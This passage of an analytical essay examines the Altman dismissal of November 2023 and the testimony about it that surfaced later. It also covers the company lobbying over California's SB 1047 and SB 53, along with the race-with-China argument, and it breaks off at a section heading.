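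The order of events is stronger evidence against the claim that AI companies invented the fear of extinction. I. J. Good and Nick Bostrom had both written about machines that might escape control before OpenAI existed. In February 2015, when he had no AI company to advertise, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Among the 2023 signatories, Bengio worked at a university, and Hinton had just left Google so that he could criticise it freely. Their support for the warning is more credible than the companies' support, although the Center for AI Safety, which gathered the signatures, had received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy a few months before.

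Academics can warn about AI independently and still rely on companies for their facts. Companies supplied much of the evidence that the fear of AI had become urgent, though they had not invented that fear. The pause letter cited *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, by Microsoft researchers, and OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 to show that AI was becoming competitive with people at general tasks. In Scientific American, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender called both papers examples of corporate junk science. Few outsiders could check the results, because OpenAI kept the model and its training data to itself.

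A company can also exploit an old idea. In November 2023 Altman told an interviewer, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct." His public statements fit two explanations. He may have used the fear of extinction while OpenAI needed attention and dropped it once investors and regulators disliked it, or working with ChatGPT may have reassured him.

Although Kayser-Bril talks of strategy, he doubts that executives secretly agreed on a plan. He supposes they noticed how well the story worked and pushed it. This accusation is more plausible because it could be true even if the scientists spoke first and meant what they said. To prove it, a critic would need records showing that a company chose to talk about extinction because it expected weaker rules on present harms in return. The papers from Brussels are the obvious place to look, but in the passages Perrigo quotes, OpenAI asked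 for weaker rules on the grounds that its products were safe.

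## November 2023 to May 2026: the dismissal of Sam Altman and the contest over its meaning

In 2017 OpenAI's founders argued over how to keep any one person from controlling AGI. By 2023 the main safeguard was a non-profit board that could dismiss the chief executive. That November the board dismissed Sam Altman, then agreed within five days to take him back. The directors said little about their reasons, so outsiders had to guess. Much of the evidence emerged only after Elon Musk sued OpenAI and his lawyers questioned witnesses under oath.

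### Five days in November

On Friday 17 November, four of OpenAI's six directors removed Altman as chief executive. They were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, head of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of the research centre CSET. The other two were Altman and Greg Brockman, who lost his post as chairman. OpenAI (2023) announced the removal and gave one reason, that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had made it harder for the directors to do their job. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

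The board did not explain what Altman had been less than candid about. A company spokesperson did not immediately respond when the Associated Press (2023) asked. Brockman resigned the same day, and reports of three more departures followed within hours. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) had already called the dismissal a coup in its headline.

Over the weekend Murati tried to rehire Altman, whom she had replaced, according to Fortune (2023). On Sunday the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Late that night Microsoft hired Altman and Brockman, which seemed to end any chance of their return, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Microsoft hired the ex CEO of OpenAI*.

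On Monday employees published a letter to the board, threatening to quit and join Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. About 500 people signed at first, and by the end of the day 747 of the 770 employees (97%) had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* reports that the employees called the directors "incapable of overseeing OpenAI". They also complained that the directors had rejected management's advice to step down in favour of a more qualified board.

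The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported that the letter also accused the directors of saying that the destruction of OpenAI would be consistent with its mission. Sutskever later confirmed under oath that Toner had said something like this after executives told the board that the company would not survive without Altman. Her remark had some logic, because a charity set up to benefit humanity does not have to preserve its own company in all circumstances. But it was disastrous to say this to people whose jobs and savings depended on that company.

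Murati and Sutskever both signed the letter, which demanded that the board resign over Altman's dismissal. Sutskever was a board member and had voted for the dismissal three days earlier.

Late on Tuesday 21 November, the directors gave in and agreed to reinstate Altman. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a technology executive, became chairman, and the economist Larry Summers also joined the board. Altman did not regain his board seat until March 2024.

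### What each side stood to lose

Many employees were about to receive a great deal of money from a sale of their shares. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, was preparing to lead the purchase at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The dismissal put the deal in doubt, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's $86 billion share sale in jeopardy after Altman firing* (2023). Heeter and Clark reported in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* that the deal was back on track once Altman returned, and that the investors planned to buy up to $1 billion of stock. Gulf News later reported that OpenAI had completed the sale. If the employees had sold the whole $1 billion and shared it equally, each would have received about $1.3 million. Some held far more shares than others, and outside investors could sell too, but the sum was large enough to influence almost anyone.

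Microsoft was a major investor in OpenAI and supplied the computing power on which OpenAI trained and ran its models. Altman's return would preserve the value of Microsoft's investment. If he did not return, Microsoft could still protect itself by hiring him and most of OpenAI's staff.

OpenAI had arranged for its independent directors to hold no shares, so that they would put the mission before profit. Each side had reason to doubt the other's judgement, because the directors would lose no money if the company collapsed, while the employees, managers and investors on the other side would lose a lot.

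### Three explanations and a law firm's summary

Because the board stayed silent, outsiders had to explain the dismissal themselves. Some thought the directors had panicked about a dangerous new AI system, which made OpenAI's technology seem formidable. Others saw a coup by effective altruists, which discredited the safety community, or a personal quarrel, which allowed everybody to move on. There is no evidence that anyone had to plant these stories, since reporters had a dramatic event to cover and almost no official reasons for it. Shear undercut the panic explanation within days by writing on X that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety.

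In December a committee of Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In a summary published in March 2024, OpenAI said the dismissal resulted from a loss of trust between Altman and the board, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development, the company's finances or its statements to investors and customers. It said that the directors had acted within their powers, but hastily, without a full inquiry and without hearing Altman's side, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

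This became the official account. It falls short of an acquittal, although it sounds like one, because a board can have good reason to dismiss someone it is not obliged to dismiss. WilmerHale also found that the board's original statement accurately described its reasons, which means that the directors acted because they thought Altman was not candid with them. The summary does not address whether they were right. Taylor told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith and that the cause was "simply a breakdown in trust", according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024). That phrase could describe trust lost through a misunderstanding or through lying.

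OpenAI did not publish the full report, so outsiders cannot check the committee's summary of what the lawyers found. Taylor and Summers had joined the board as part of the settlement that reinstated Altman, and finding him unfit would have reopened the crisis they had just helped to end. That does not make the findings wrong, and Sutskever later said he knew of no reason to doubt either man's independence.

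### Toner's account and the exit agreements

In May 2024 Toner gave her account of the dismissal in a podcast interview, which Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member* reproduces. She said the directors learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, and that Altman had not told them he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, although he presented himself as a director with no financial interest in the company. She also said he gave them inaccurate information several times about OpenAI's few formal safety procedures, and lied to other directors to get her off the board after she co-wrote a paper that seemed more favorable to Anthropic than to OpenAI.

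Toner admitted that Altman could give an innocent-sounding explanation for any single incident. She based her case on the number of incidents and on the accounts of two executives, who told the directors in October 2023 that they couldn't trust him. The executives sent screenshots and used the phrase "psychological abuse".

On Toner's account, safety had something to do with the dismissal, although a reader could easily conclude otherwise from WilmerHale's finding that it "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety." She claimed that the board could not tell whether the company's safety checks worked, because it could not rely on what Altman told it about them. She did not claim that the board had found a model too dangerous to release.

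Taylor replied, without disputing any of her examples, that he was disappointed she kept revisiting the matter. He repeated what the review had ruled out and added that more than 95% of employees had asked for Altman's return.

That same month, the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper revealed one reason so few former employees had spoken up. OpenAI's exit agreement barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives and from admitting that the agreement existed, as Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* recounts. If they refused to sign, the company could cancel shares they had already earned. Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares, the clause should not have existed, and he was embarrassed. "i did not know this was happening and i should have," he wrote.

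Vox then published company documents with Altman's signature on them. Business Insider reported that one was dated 10 April 2023. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reports that other senior executives had signed such papers. Altman's signature makes his claim of ignorance harder to accept, though he may have signed without reading the clause. In a 2025 court declaration, Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Anthropic, called Altman "a person of low integrity" and said he had lied to staff about how much he knew, according to Fortune (2025).

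The exit agreements were the closest anyone came to buying the public account of this episode. People who had seen Altman at work stood to lose money if they described him unfavourably, and OpenAI never had to carry out that threat for it to work. Until May 2024, outsiders who took former employees' silence as a sign that they had little to complain about were relying on evidence that the company had distorted.

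### Sutskever's memo

On 1 October 2025 lawyers for Musk and OpenAI questioned Sutskever under oath. The *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* is the fullest first-hand account of how the dismissal came about. Sutskever had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors, probably at D'Angelo's request. He began it by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", and he thought dismissal was the right response. He sent the memo as a disappearing email and did not show it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the board's discussions "disappear".

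Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. He had waited until most of the directors were not obviously friendly with Altman, which happened after a series of departures from the board. This is evidence against the idea that a sudden discovery frightened the board into action.

A serious weakness of the memo is that Sutskever did not check several of its claims with the people involved. Most or all of its screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever wrote that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out as its head for similar behaviour. He had heard this from Murati, who was passing on a conversation with another executive, Brad Lightcap, and he never asked Lightcap about it. He also repeated a damaging claim about Brockman's past without asking Brockman, and accused Altman of misreporting the views of Jason Kwon, a company lawyer, without speaking to Kwon. Asked why he had not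 consulted the people he named, he said it hadn't occurred to him. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", but that no new facts had changed his mind.

The directors heard similar complaints from two senior executives, but on many points the directors had only one source, so the executives' agreement on those points was not independent confirmation.

OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, used the deposition to explore the theory of an effective-altruist coup. She asked about Toner's association with Open Philanthropy and about the marriage of its former head, Holden Karnofsky, to Daniela Amodei of Anthropic. Sutskever said that Toner's article had praised Anthropic and that he had thought publishing it was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director. He also said that he had at one point supported removing her.

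Sutskever also described a proposal, made on the weekend after the dismissal, for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. Dario and Daniela Amodei joined a call with the board and expressed excitement. Sutskever was very unhappy about the idea, but the other directors were "a lot more supportive", and he remembered Toner as the most supportive. The talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. He did not know who had approached whom.

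The board's merger talks with Anthropic began after it dismissed Altman, so they do little to explain the dismissal. Sutskever, who had pressed for Altman's removal, opposed the merger. Murati, who supplied most of the evidence, campaigned for Altman's return. D'Angelo kept his seat under the new arrangement. The board also appointed two interim chief executives in three days, which does not suggest that it had lined up Anthropic's leaders beforehand. The talks were still a legitimate concern, because Anthropic was a competitor whose leaders had personal ties to one director's circle.

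A personal quarrel is a more plausible explanation. In his memo, Sutskever complained that Altman had undermined him and set Jakub Pachocki, the director of research, against him by telling the two men conflicting things about how the company would be run. If Altman did this, he also showed the lack of candour that the board complained about, so the quarrel and the official reason for his dismissal may have been largely the same thing.

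### The New Yorker investigation and the trial

In April 2026 the New Yorker published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) reports that the investigation drew on memos by OpenAI staff, including Sutskever and Dario Amodei, and described the memos as an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations. Some directors had concluded that Altman's position "entrusted him with the future of humanity, but he could not be trusted". Sutskever and Amodei both went on to found competitors of OpenAI.

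The article's title was "Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?" The two reporters talked to the legal scholar Kate Klonick about the 16,000-word piece and how Altman sells his products to investors, regulators and world leaders (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz (2026), in *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz*). The title combines an accusation about Altman's character with the premise that one executive might decide everyone's future. Fierce critics and devoted employees of Altman can both accept that premise, but evidence that he misled colleagues does not support it.

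Musk's case went to trial in Oakland later that month. He accused Altman and Brockman of betraying OpenAI's charitable purpose, and he wanted the court to remove Altman. He also owned a competitor, xAI, which had become part of his rocket company SpaceX. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reported that OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic were all moving towards selling shares to the public. The Standard reported that a defeat could have cost OpenAI about $150 billion and led to the removal of its leaders. Musk therefore stood to gain commercially even if he sincerely believed his complaint.

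Musk's motive for suing is no reason to discount the documents and testimony his lawsuit produced. Nearly all the witnesses had interests of their own, and those matter more in weighing the evidence.

| Witness | Evidence about Altman's honesty | Position or interest |
|---|---|---|
| Mira Murati | He was "not always" honest with her by autumn 2023 | Runs a competing AI company |
| Ilya Sutskever | Confirmed writing the memo that alleged a pattern of lying | Runs a competing AI company, but still owned OpenAI shares in late 2025 |
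| Helen Toner | Described a pattern involving honesty and resistance to oversight | Lost her board seat when Altman returned |
| Joshua Achiam | Altman had been honest in all their direct dealings | Works for OpenAI |
| Bret Taylor | Altman had been open about his conflicts of interest | Chairs OpenAI's board |

Sutskever's evidence stands out because it went against his financial interest in OpenAI. He still owned OpenAI shares, which had risen in value since he left, and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. His competing company gave him an opposing incentive, but he had written the memo in 2023, before that company existed.

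Murati gave the most specific evidence about safety. In a video deposition, she said Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal board that reviewed models before release. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "no" when asked whether he was telling the truth. The section of Sutskever's memo on Kwon and GPT-4 Turbo seems to cover the same episode. Sutskever admitted that he did not know whether the model was eventually reviewed, or whether Altman had wanted it to be. Murati's testimony is therefore evidence that Altman misled her about a safety procedure, but not that OpenAI released an unreviewed model.

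The court also saw a memo that Murati wrote to Altman in September 2022, more than a year before the dismissal. She complained of "constant panic" and of trying to do everything at once. Her complaints were more about management than honesty, but the memo shows she was unhappy with his leadership long before she had a company of her own to promote.

Under cross-examination, Altman said he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk* reports that when Musk's lawyer challenged the word "believe" in a similar answer, Altman changed it to a plain yes. When told that people he had worked with called him a liar, he replied that he had heard people say so. He repeatedly said he had not seen the testimony that the lawyer put to him. Documents also showed that he had billions of dollars invested in companies that did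 business with OpenAI. He said he generally withdrew from decisions where he might have a conflict of interest.

The defence tried to turn the question of trust against Musk. Altman testified that Musk had sought a controlling stake in OpenAI or a merger with Tesla, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). When the co-founders asked what would happen to his control if he died, Musk supposedly said it might pass to his children.

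The advisory jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the claims. Neither the jury nor the judge had to decide who was telling the truth. Even a verdict on the substance would not have settled whether the board was right to dismiss Altman in 2023, because the claims were about whether he and Brockman had betrayed a charity. OpenAI's supporters could fairly call the result a legal victory, but it did not clear Altman's name.

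### Whether the board only explained itself badly

Perhaps the directors had a reasonable case and presented it badly. They told almost nobody in advance except their lawyers, and afterwards gave the staff one vague sentence. Sutskever said the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced. He had expected the employees not to feel strongly either way. Fewer of them might have signed the letter on Monday if they had read on Friday night what the court heard in 2026.

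The directors had some excuse for their secrecy. Toner said they were sure that Altman would do everything in his power to stop them if he got any hint of their plan. But the secrecy also kept them from preparing the staff and investors or writing a decent public statement. They could have said more once the vote was over, but much of their evidence was second-hand, and publishing it would have exposed Murati, who had supplied most of it and was by then running the company.

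The conduct of Murati and Sutskever is the best argument against blaming the board's failure entirely on poor communication. They had largely assembled the case against Altman and didn't need it explained to them, yet both signed the letter. Sutskever said he did so to save the company from destruction, and Murati said she feared it would fall apart, according to Particle.news' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*. If the two best-informed executives changed sides while still believing that Altman had been dishonest, a better press release would probably not have kept the other employees on the board's side.

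The employees' letter is poor evidence of what they thought of Altman's honesty, although Taylor and OpenAI's lawyers both relied on it. Toner said managers presented the choice as Altman's immediate return or the end of the company. Employees could have signed because they admired him, wanted to sell their shares, loved their team or feared retaliation, and their signatures don't show which.

A clearer explanation would have helped most on Friday and Saturday, before Microsoft made its offer and while Murati was still in charge. She was the only person whose public support might have changed the outcome, and the board promoted her without securing it first.

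### What made Altman hard to remove

Altman said he had no financial interest in OpenAI, and the board had the legal right to dismiss him. His power came from what other people would do if he left. A calculation with invented numbers shows how this can work even among people who have a low opinion of their boss.

Suppose an employee has $1 million of shares to sell. She thinks the sale has a 90% chance of going ahead if Altman returns and a 30% chance if he does not, because her colleagues would leave and the buyers would withdraw. His return is then worth (0.9 − 0.3) × $1 million = $600,000 to her, whatever she thinks of his honesty. If she expected her colleagues to stay under a new chief executive, she might put the chance of a sale without him at 80%, and his return would be worth only $100,000. Most of his value to her therefore depends on what she expects her colleagues to do, and they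 are making the same guess about her. An executive can become indispensable in this way without exceptional ability, once enough people expect the others to follow him.

Equity therefore gave the employees a reason to want Altman back, but how strong that reason was depended on a shared belief about him. Microsoft's power depended much less on such beliefs. Its offer allowed more than 700 people to make a credible threat to leave together, because they would not have to find another employer with enough chips to continue their work. Microsoft could make the offer because it had money and computing power, and it could have offered the same support to Murati or Shear. The public evidence does not show whether it backed Altman because it thought he was irreplaceable or because it wanted the staff, who wanted him back.

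OpenAI later lost both Sutskever and Murati, who had also seemed hard to replace, yet by May 2026 investors valued it at $852 billion, about ten times its valuation in the 2023 share sale. This does not prove that OpenAI could have done as well without Altman. The five days after his dismissal did not test that either, because the company had two interim chief executives in that time and most of its staff were threatening to leave.

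The belief that AGI would decide humanity's future gave the directors a reason to dismiss Altman for conduct that another board might have met with a warning. It also gave idealistic employees a reason to save OpenAI, if they thought a careful company had to be at the frontier. The staff's financial interests favored only saving the company, much as money had nearly swayed Brockman and Sutskever in 2017.

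Sutskever said in his deposition that whoever ended up running the company that builds AGI would very probably be good at handling power, and that the choice would resemble one between politicians. He no longer expected that person to be a saint. OpenAI responded to the crisis with a larger board, a stronger conflict-of-interest policy and a whistleblower hotline. These changes may help complaints reach the directors sooner, and with better evidence than second-hand screenshots, but they would not help directors who acted on those complaints while employees had shares to sell and a larger company was offering to hire them all.

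## 2024 to 2026: how companies argued over binding rules

OpenAI's directors failed to hold their chief executive to account in 2023. The following year, California's legislature considered a bill that would have provided some of that oversight from outside the company. Companies that had called for regulation in general now had to support or oppose a specific bill, and several did so in long letters. Comparing those letters with later versions of the bill gives better evidence of influence than a guest list does.

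### California's SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered AI models that cost at least $100 million and took 10²⁶ calculations to train, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Developers would have had to test whether a model could help someone attack public infrastructure or make a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon, as The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) explains. They would also have had to write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down. The bill would have protected employees who reported dangers.

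Early versions went further and would have created a state agency, the Frontier Model Division. They would also have let the state sue developers for large penalties before any harm occurred, and required developers to certify their account of a model's risks under penalty of perjury.

The bill's supporters also had interests and backers. One sponsor was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the 2023 extinction statement. Fortune (2024) reported that Open Philanthropy funded the center and that its director, Dan Hendrycks, advised Musk's company xAI. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists the other sponsors as the youth group Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. The state Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 in May.

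### What the opponents wrote

In June, Meta complained that the bill required companies to meet standards that did not exist and put "unrealistic obligations" on those that give their models away, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Meta had a lot at stake because people had downloaded its Llama model more than 300 million times and Meta could not control how they used it. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024), which all work on open software or models, also objected. They wrote that they supported responsible development but feared the bill would harm the open-source community.

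Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm, told Wiener that its funds held stakes in nearly 100 AI developers. It argued that the $100 million threshold would not protect start-ups, because many of them had raised more than that. But a company can raise $100 million without spending that much on training one model. The firm also wrote that at least three existing models exceeded a lower threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ calculations. The clause it quoted applied that threshold to fine-tuning (training a finished model further), whereas the three models had needed that much for their entire training. Its argument about altered copies of large models was stronger, because the text set no minimum for some of them and could have covered a small company that adapted an open model.

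The firm also used Stigler's argument that regulation protects established companies. It wrote that big technology firms have "armies of lawyers", so the paperwork would help them and handicap start-ups. By that reasoning, Google and Meta should have welcomed the law, but they opposed it. Google claimed that the law would make California one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI.

In a letter circulated by Y Combinator, the start-up investor that Sam Altman once ran, more than 130 founders warned that developers could go "to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". The bill actually made it a crime to lie to the state about a model's design or testing. Andreessen Horowitz made the argument more carefully, writing that company officers would have to swear to imprecise estimates and might be prosecuted for leaving out a remote disaster. But by the firm's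 own account of California law, perjury requires a person to know the relevant facts, so an honest mistake would be unlikely to qualify. According to *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025), the Brookings Institution, a think tank, called the jail claim one of many misrepresentations of the bill.

### Anthropic's amendments

On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) wrote that it did not support the bill in its current form but would if legislators made all the changes it listed. It argued that the state should not prescribe safety measures in such a new field. Its own safety policy had taken months to draft and still proved ambiguous when the company first applied it to a product. Anthropic wanted every large developer to design and publish its own safety plan. The state would punish lies about the plan, and a developer would share liability if a defect in its plan contributed to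 a catastrophe.

Liability after the fact works least well for the worst disasters, because the developer may be unable to pay for all the damage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an accident would cause $100 billion of damage and the developer could pay at most $20 billion. The developer would bear a fifth of the loss, so it would have a financial reason to spend only about a fifth of what prevention is worth to everyone. Anthropic presented it as an advantage that sceptics could ignore risks they did not believe in, "at their own peril", but in a disaster of this size most of the loss would fall on other people.

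In August, legislators amended the bill. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported Wiener's comment that the changes took Anthropic's concerns into account.

| Anthropic's request in July | The text after the August amendments |
|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Abolished, with some of its powers moved to an existing agency |
| Before any harm, penalise only missing or false safety plans and imminent dangers | Civil penalties only for actual harm or imminent threats, but the attorney general could seek court orders earlier |
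| Remove references to perjury | No criminal penalties for perjury |
| Consider the quality of a company's plan when deciding liability | Included |
| Cover altered models only above $10 million or 10% of the original's cost, whichever is greater | Covered from $10 million |
| Allow 15 days instead of 72 hours to report an incident | Not adopted |
| Narrow the protection of whistleblowers | Not adopted |
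| Drop the duty of cloud companies to identify large customers | Not adopted |

Maginative and Pluribus News describe several of these changes, and Anthropic's second letter lists the requests that failed. Others had also asked for some of the changes. Andreessen Horowitz had attacked the perjury clause and the new agency, and critics in the open-source community had sought relief for people who adapt models. Anthropic influenced the text, but its letter does not show how much would have changed anyway.

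Legislators had strengthened the bill's whistleblower protections in June, soon after the press revealed OpenAI's exit agreements. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI earlier that year, told the news site CalMatters that such protections might have prevented or exposed a breach he said he witnessed in 2022, when Microsoft released an OpenAI model to a few thousand users in India without approval. Anthropic wanted to protect only direct employees who reported false statements about a safety plan or a failure to follow it. It feared that broader wording would encourage people to leak trade secrets for unrelated reasons. That worry is legitimate, but the change would also have made it riskier for staff to report a danger that the company's plan had overlooked. Meta, Microsoft and Google attacked other parts of the bill at length and hardly mentioned whistleblowers.

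On 21 August Dario Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain. Anthropic (2024) thought the cost was manageable for companies like itself. It also saw an advantage in making every large developer adopt a safety plan, since some had none and others were vague about theirs. The requirement would have made Anthropic's rivals pay for something it was already doing, and it might also have benefited the public.

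### OpenAI's preference for Congress

OpenAI (2024) announced its opposition on the same day, after legislators had removed the criminal penalties. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, argued that weapons risks were a matter of national security, which federal agencies understood better than California agencies. He also warned that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation, drive engineers out of California and weaken the United States against China.

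In *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), Senator Scott Wiener replied that Kwon's letter did not criticise a single provision of the bill. This was nearly right, since Kwon objected to state officials enforcing the safety plans but not to anything the plans had to contain. Wiener also said the bill asked companies to do what they had already promised in public.

Kwon had a reasonable case that one federal law would be better than fifty state laws, and Wiener agreed. LAist reports that Wiener probably would not have proposed SB 1047 if Congress had acted. But the three federal bills that Kwon said OpenAI supported would have backed a government institute for AI safety, given researchers access to computing power and paid for AI education. As he described them, none would have required OpenAI to do anything. In 2023, Altman had asked senators to introduce licensing.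 Amodei told Newsom that in theory federal rules might be best, but he doubted that Congress would pass any in time. By February 2026, Congress had still not acted.

This is the clearest example of the difference between supporting regulation in general and supporting a particular law. OpenAI may have sincerely preferred federal rules, but a company gives up nothing by asking for rules that do not exist while opposing the only binding ones on offer.

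### Newsom's veto

The Assembly passed Senator Scott Wiener's AI bill by 49 votes to 15, according to his office's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (Los Angeles Times, 2024) reports that the final text would have required developers to submit their safety plans to the attorney general, who could have held them liable for harm.

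Newsom's (2024) objections to the bill partly conflicted with those of the companies. He objected that it covered only the largest models, although smaller ones might prove as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether anyone was using a model for critical decisions or sensitive data. Andreessen Horowitz, by contrast, had complained that it would cover too many small developers. Newsom also contradicted OpenAI's main argument by rejecting the view that California had no role in national security and writing that a California-only approach might be warranted if Congress did nothing.

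The companies got the result they wanted and had many ways to reach the governor. Members of California's delegation to Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, had also urged a veto. Newsom's stated reasons may have hidden economic ones, since he began his message by noting that California had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. At an event in May he had warned against chasing "a shiny object" with too much regulation, so he had doubts before Anthropic, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz sent their summer letters. He did not repeat the jail story. The veto meets Carpenter and Moss's conditions of interest and opportunity, but nobody has shown that the companies caused it.

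### The laws that followed

Wiener tried again with SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, most of them within 15 days, the period Anthropic had requested for SB 1047. Its heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Zeff reports that Anthropic was the only major AI company to endorse the bill. OpenAI's policy staff lobbied against it and again asked for uniform federal rules.

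SB 53 omits the liability rule that Anthropic had called the core of its own proposal. In his 2024 letter to Newsom, Amodei warned that a law requiring only transparency would let companies publish very weak plans and face only public disapproval. SB 53 does impose fines, but mainly for failing to publish or follow a plan. Anthropic accepted a law with few of the stronger incentives it had called essential, and OpenAI opposed it. Anthropic may have judged that a weak law was the best it could get after the veto.

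New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Before signing, Hochul negotiated changes that brought it closer to SB 53 and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. When the act's sponsor, Alex Bores, then ran for Congress, an industry-funded super PAC targeted him with many attack ads.

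Another approach would have private bodies regulate AI developers. SB 813, introduced in California in 2025, proposed that the state license private bodies to certify developers, who could cite the certificate as a defence in court. AB 1405, also from 2025, proposed that AI auditors register with the state. In his August 2024 letter, Amodei had mentioned private regulators as a possible way to enforce safety plans and linked to *Regulatory Markets* (2023). That paper argues that a government could supervise five or ten private regulators more easily than a thousand AI companies. It also acknowledges that private regulators might collude with the firms they inspect to undermine the government's goals, since those firms are their customers, and that the state would still have to pay for strong oversight. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* prefers private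 governance partly because a central regulator might be captured, but companies could capture private regulators too.

### The race with China

In nearly all of these disputes, opponents of state rules argued that the United States was in a race with China. The argument holds only if Chinese developers are close enough to catch up, the American lead matters for security or prosperity, the proposed rule would slow American developers enough to endanger that lead, and losing it would do more harm than the rule would prevent.

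The first premise, that China is close, is the strongest. In August 2024, Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the AI company Databricks, noted that three of the six best open models came from China. He predicted that if SB 1047 passed, foreign open models, probably Chinese, would overtake American ones within a year. Newsom vetoed the bill, but in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek still released an open model that rivalled some of the best American ones. This supports the premise, but it also suggests that other things matter more than Californian safety plans.

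The second premise also has a serious case behind it, one that people can accept without a financial stake in an AI company. AI can help with cyberattacks, weapons and surveillance, and a state that falls behind might have to accept another's terms. If developers elsewhere build on Chinese open models because American companies no longer release their own, China gains influence regardless of who has the best closed model.

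Whether concern for the American lead justifies opposing a particular rule depends on how long the rule would delay a model. If American developers led by 26 weeks and safety tests delayed each new model by two weeks, delays that added up over four generations would cut the lead to 18 weeks. The same delays would eliminate an eight-week lead. OpenAI's letter estimated neither the lead nor the delay. According to Engadget, SB 1047 would have applied to any company doing business in California, so it would have covered Chinese companies doing business there, and moving to another state would not have been enough to escape it.

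Many groups gain when officials think of AI as a race. Developers can ask for lighter rules and more public support. In its letter opposing SB 1047, OpenAI also suggested that states help build data centres and power plants. Defence contractors can expect more orders, and officials can claim larger budgets and more authority. Chip makers gain from spending on American data centres but lose when fear of China leads to a ban on exports.

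In March 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both cited the race with China in their proposals for the White House's AI Action Plan, but they asked for different things. OpenAI asked for relief from state laws and argued that American developers had to be free to train on copyrighted works because Chinese developers would use them anyway. Anthropic asked for tighter controls on chip exports and for government tests of powerful models. Each company would benefit from its own proposals, since OpenAI would face fewer legal restrictions and export controls hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

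The Trump administration also applied the idea inconsistently. It wanted to stop states from regulating AI, partly to stay ahead of China, but supported sales of powerful Nvidia chips to China. *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington* (Pigman, 2026) reports that Amodei visited Congress to support a ban on those sales. The administration can argue that chip sales earn money for American firms and keep China dependent on them. Even so, a supply of better chips would help Chinese developers more than a few weeks of safety testing in California would.

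Pre-emption, a federal law or order that blocks the states from regulating the same matter, became the main demand of companies that disliked state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Trump signed an executive order against such laws that December, but Pigman reports that by February 2026 the administration's efforts to ban them had not succeeded and dozens of states had introduced hundreds of proposals. Pre-emption could still lead to stronger regulation if Congress replaced the state laws with a stricter national one. If Congress replaced them with nothing, companies would be left without rules, an outcome OpenAI did not openly ask for in its 2024 letter. The Senate vote shows that talk of a race with China had not persuaded even most Republican senators to accept that outcome.

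### David Sacks's charge against Anthropic

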